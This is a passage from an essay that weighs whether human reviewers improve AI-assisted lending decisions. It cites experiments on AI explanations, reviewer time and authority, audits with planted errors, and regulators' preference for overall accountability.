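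*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reports a field experiment by Lane and colleagues on choosing innovations, which is closer to an economic decision. AI recommendations improved screening decisions when they came without reasons, but not when the same recommendations came with written reasons. According to a summary by the consultancy Okoone, 228 experienced evaluators judged nearly 50 entries to an innovation competition at MIT. When the AI recommended rejection, written reasons led evaluators to reject more of the entries that a panel of four experts would have kept.

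The experts' opinion is an imperfect standard, because nobody knows which entries would have succeeded. But the direction of the error matters for lending. If a fluent paragraph about falling sales makes it easier for an officer to justify a refusal, the people harmed are mainly good applicants.

Explanations had the opposite effect in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered questions from the American law school admission test.

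| Help that people received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 48.5% |
| The AI's answer and its probability | 47.0% |
| The AI's answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| The AI's answer and its own explanation | 72.5% |
| For comparison: the AI alone | 60% |

People who read the AI's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and answered correctly in 47.5% of the cases where it was wrong. Both figures were the highest of any group, but these people still answered incorrectly in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

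The difference probably depends on whether the reader can check the explanation. An admission test question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find the faulty step. Someone without medical training can't tell whether a blurred border on a photograph means what the AI claims. In the lending experiment on disagreement, evaluators also did better when they could compare the algorithm's reasons with a detailed file. None of these studies varied how easily people could check the reasons, so this is an inference from comparing them.

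If it is right, an explanation may be more useful to the applicant than to the officer. The bakery's owner knows why sales fell and has a strong reason to look for a flaw. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, makes the related argument that explanations must deal with the individual's own case and enable people to challenge the decision.

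### Can better conditions make review work?

The usual reply to Green is that most reviewers have never had a fair chance to review decisions properly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. It recommends testing whether reviewers have enough expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their organisation. A medical commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment* similarly lists knowledge of the system, time, authority and the practical ability to intervene. Article 26 of the AI Act covers competence, training and authority, but it covers time and evidence only if "support" includes them.

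Time is the easiest condition to check. Sixty files at eight minutes each fill an eight-hour day, leaving no time to phone the bakery. If the officer reviewed only the 15 files where the choice between lending and refusing was closest, she could spend 32 minutes on each. But time alone doesn't produce good review. Schlicker's participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, and the recruiters who spent ten seconds longer on each application were not clearly more accurate. Officers at the Chinese lender did worse in busy hours, which suggests that time matters, but this result disappears under some assumptions.

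The evidence for human review is stronger when the reviewer has information the AI lacks. Officers at the Chinese lender added more profit when they could explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow, and suppliers who received a tool for adjusting credit limits did best with customers who had few public records. A second opinion on the same evidence is much less reliable. The physicians who judged first had formed their own view of the recording, but they had no additional facts to defend it. A law that requires the reviewer to decide before seeing the AI's answer may therefore achieve less than one that requires the reviewer to contact the applicant. No experiment seems to have compared the two in lending.

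Review can't have any effect unless the reviewer can refuse the AI's advice, but that power doesn't guarantee better decisions. The car-parts buyers rejected more than half of the AI's proposals, which reduced profit. Managers who made more exceptions to hiring tests made worse hires. Fear of blame can also stop an officer from refusing the AI's advice, so a regulator could check whether the bank judges overrides more harshly than other decisions when it evaluates staff.

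A firm has to monitor its reviewers to find out whether they help. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns government agencies, suggests random audits for approvals made too fast for anyone to have checked the file, and for officials who never override the system. The law firm DLA Piper advises firms to record overrides and use patterns of disagreement to improve the system. A very fast approval can show that nobody checked the file, but the rate of overrides is harder to interpret. A regulator that expects frequent disagreement may encourage officers to reject good advice, and Green argues that a system that needs many overrides should be improved or withdrawn.

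In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes planting known errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Yin and colleagues suggested something similar as a basis for pay. The test should also count the correct decisions that reviewers overturn. Suppose an AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and reviewers correct 20% of them but also overturn 2% of its 950 correct decisions. They remove 10 errors and add 19, so the total rises from 50 to 59, yet a bank that reported only the 10 corrections would seem to have effective oversight.

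Zalando learned from its pricing experiments which overrides to block, and this is the best evidence that monitoring can improve results. A lender could find out how many of the applicants its officers refused would have repaid by lending small amounts to a random sample of them and accepting some losses. The legal requirement for a human reviewer doesn't oblige a bank to collect such evidence.

### Overall accountability or a person in each decision

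Some financial regulators doubt that involving a person in each decision is the right safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested it was more important for firms to retain overall accountability. These views did not change anyone's legal rights.

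The experiments give this view some support. A physician hears one heart sound at a time, while a hospital can compare thousands of results and notice that the AI has begun to flag too many healthy people. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual physicians to detect such failures. A bank's managers also control the model and the workload. British rules already make named senior managers answerable for particular parts of a bank's business, so regulators have someone to question when a credit model goes wrong.

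But managers who watch totals can miss the bakery's case, because the default rate can be low even when the bank wrongly refuses many applicants. An applicant who can reach a person with the authority to change the decision may bring facts that no monitoring system has, and each successful appeal also gives the bank a repayment record it would otherwise lack.

Green points out that individual review on request relies on people to complain after the decision has already harmed them, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. Applicants who appeal may also differ from those who give up. A bank could correct for this by having an officer ask a random sample of refused applicants what their files left out.
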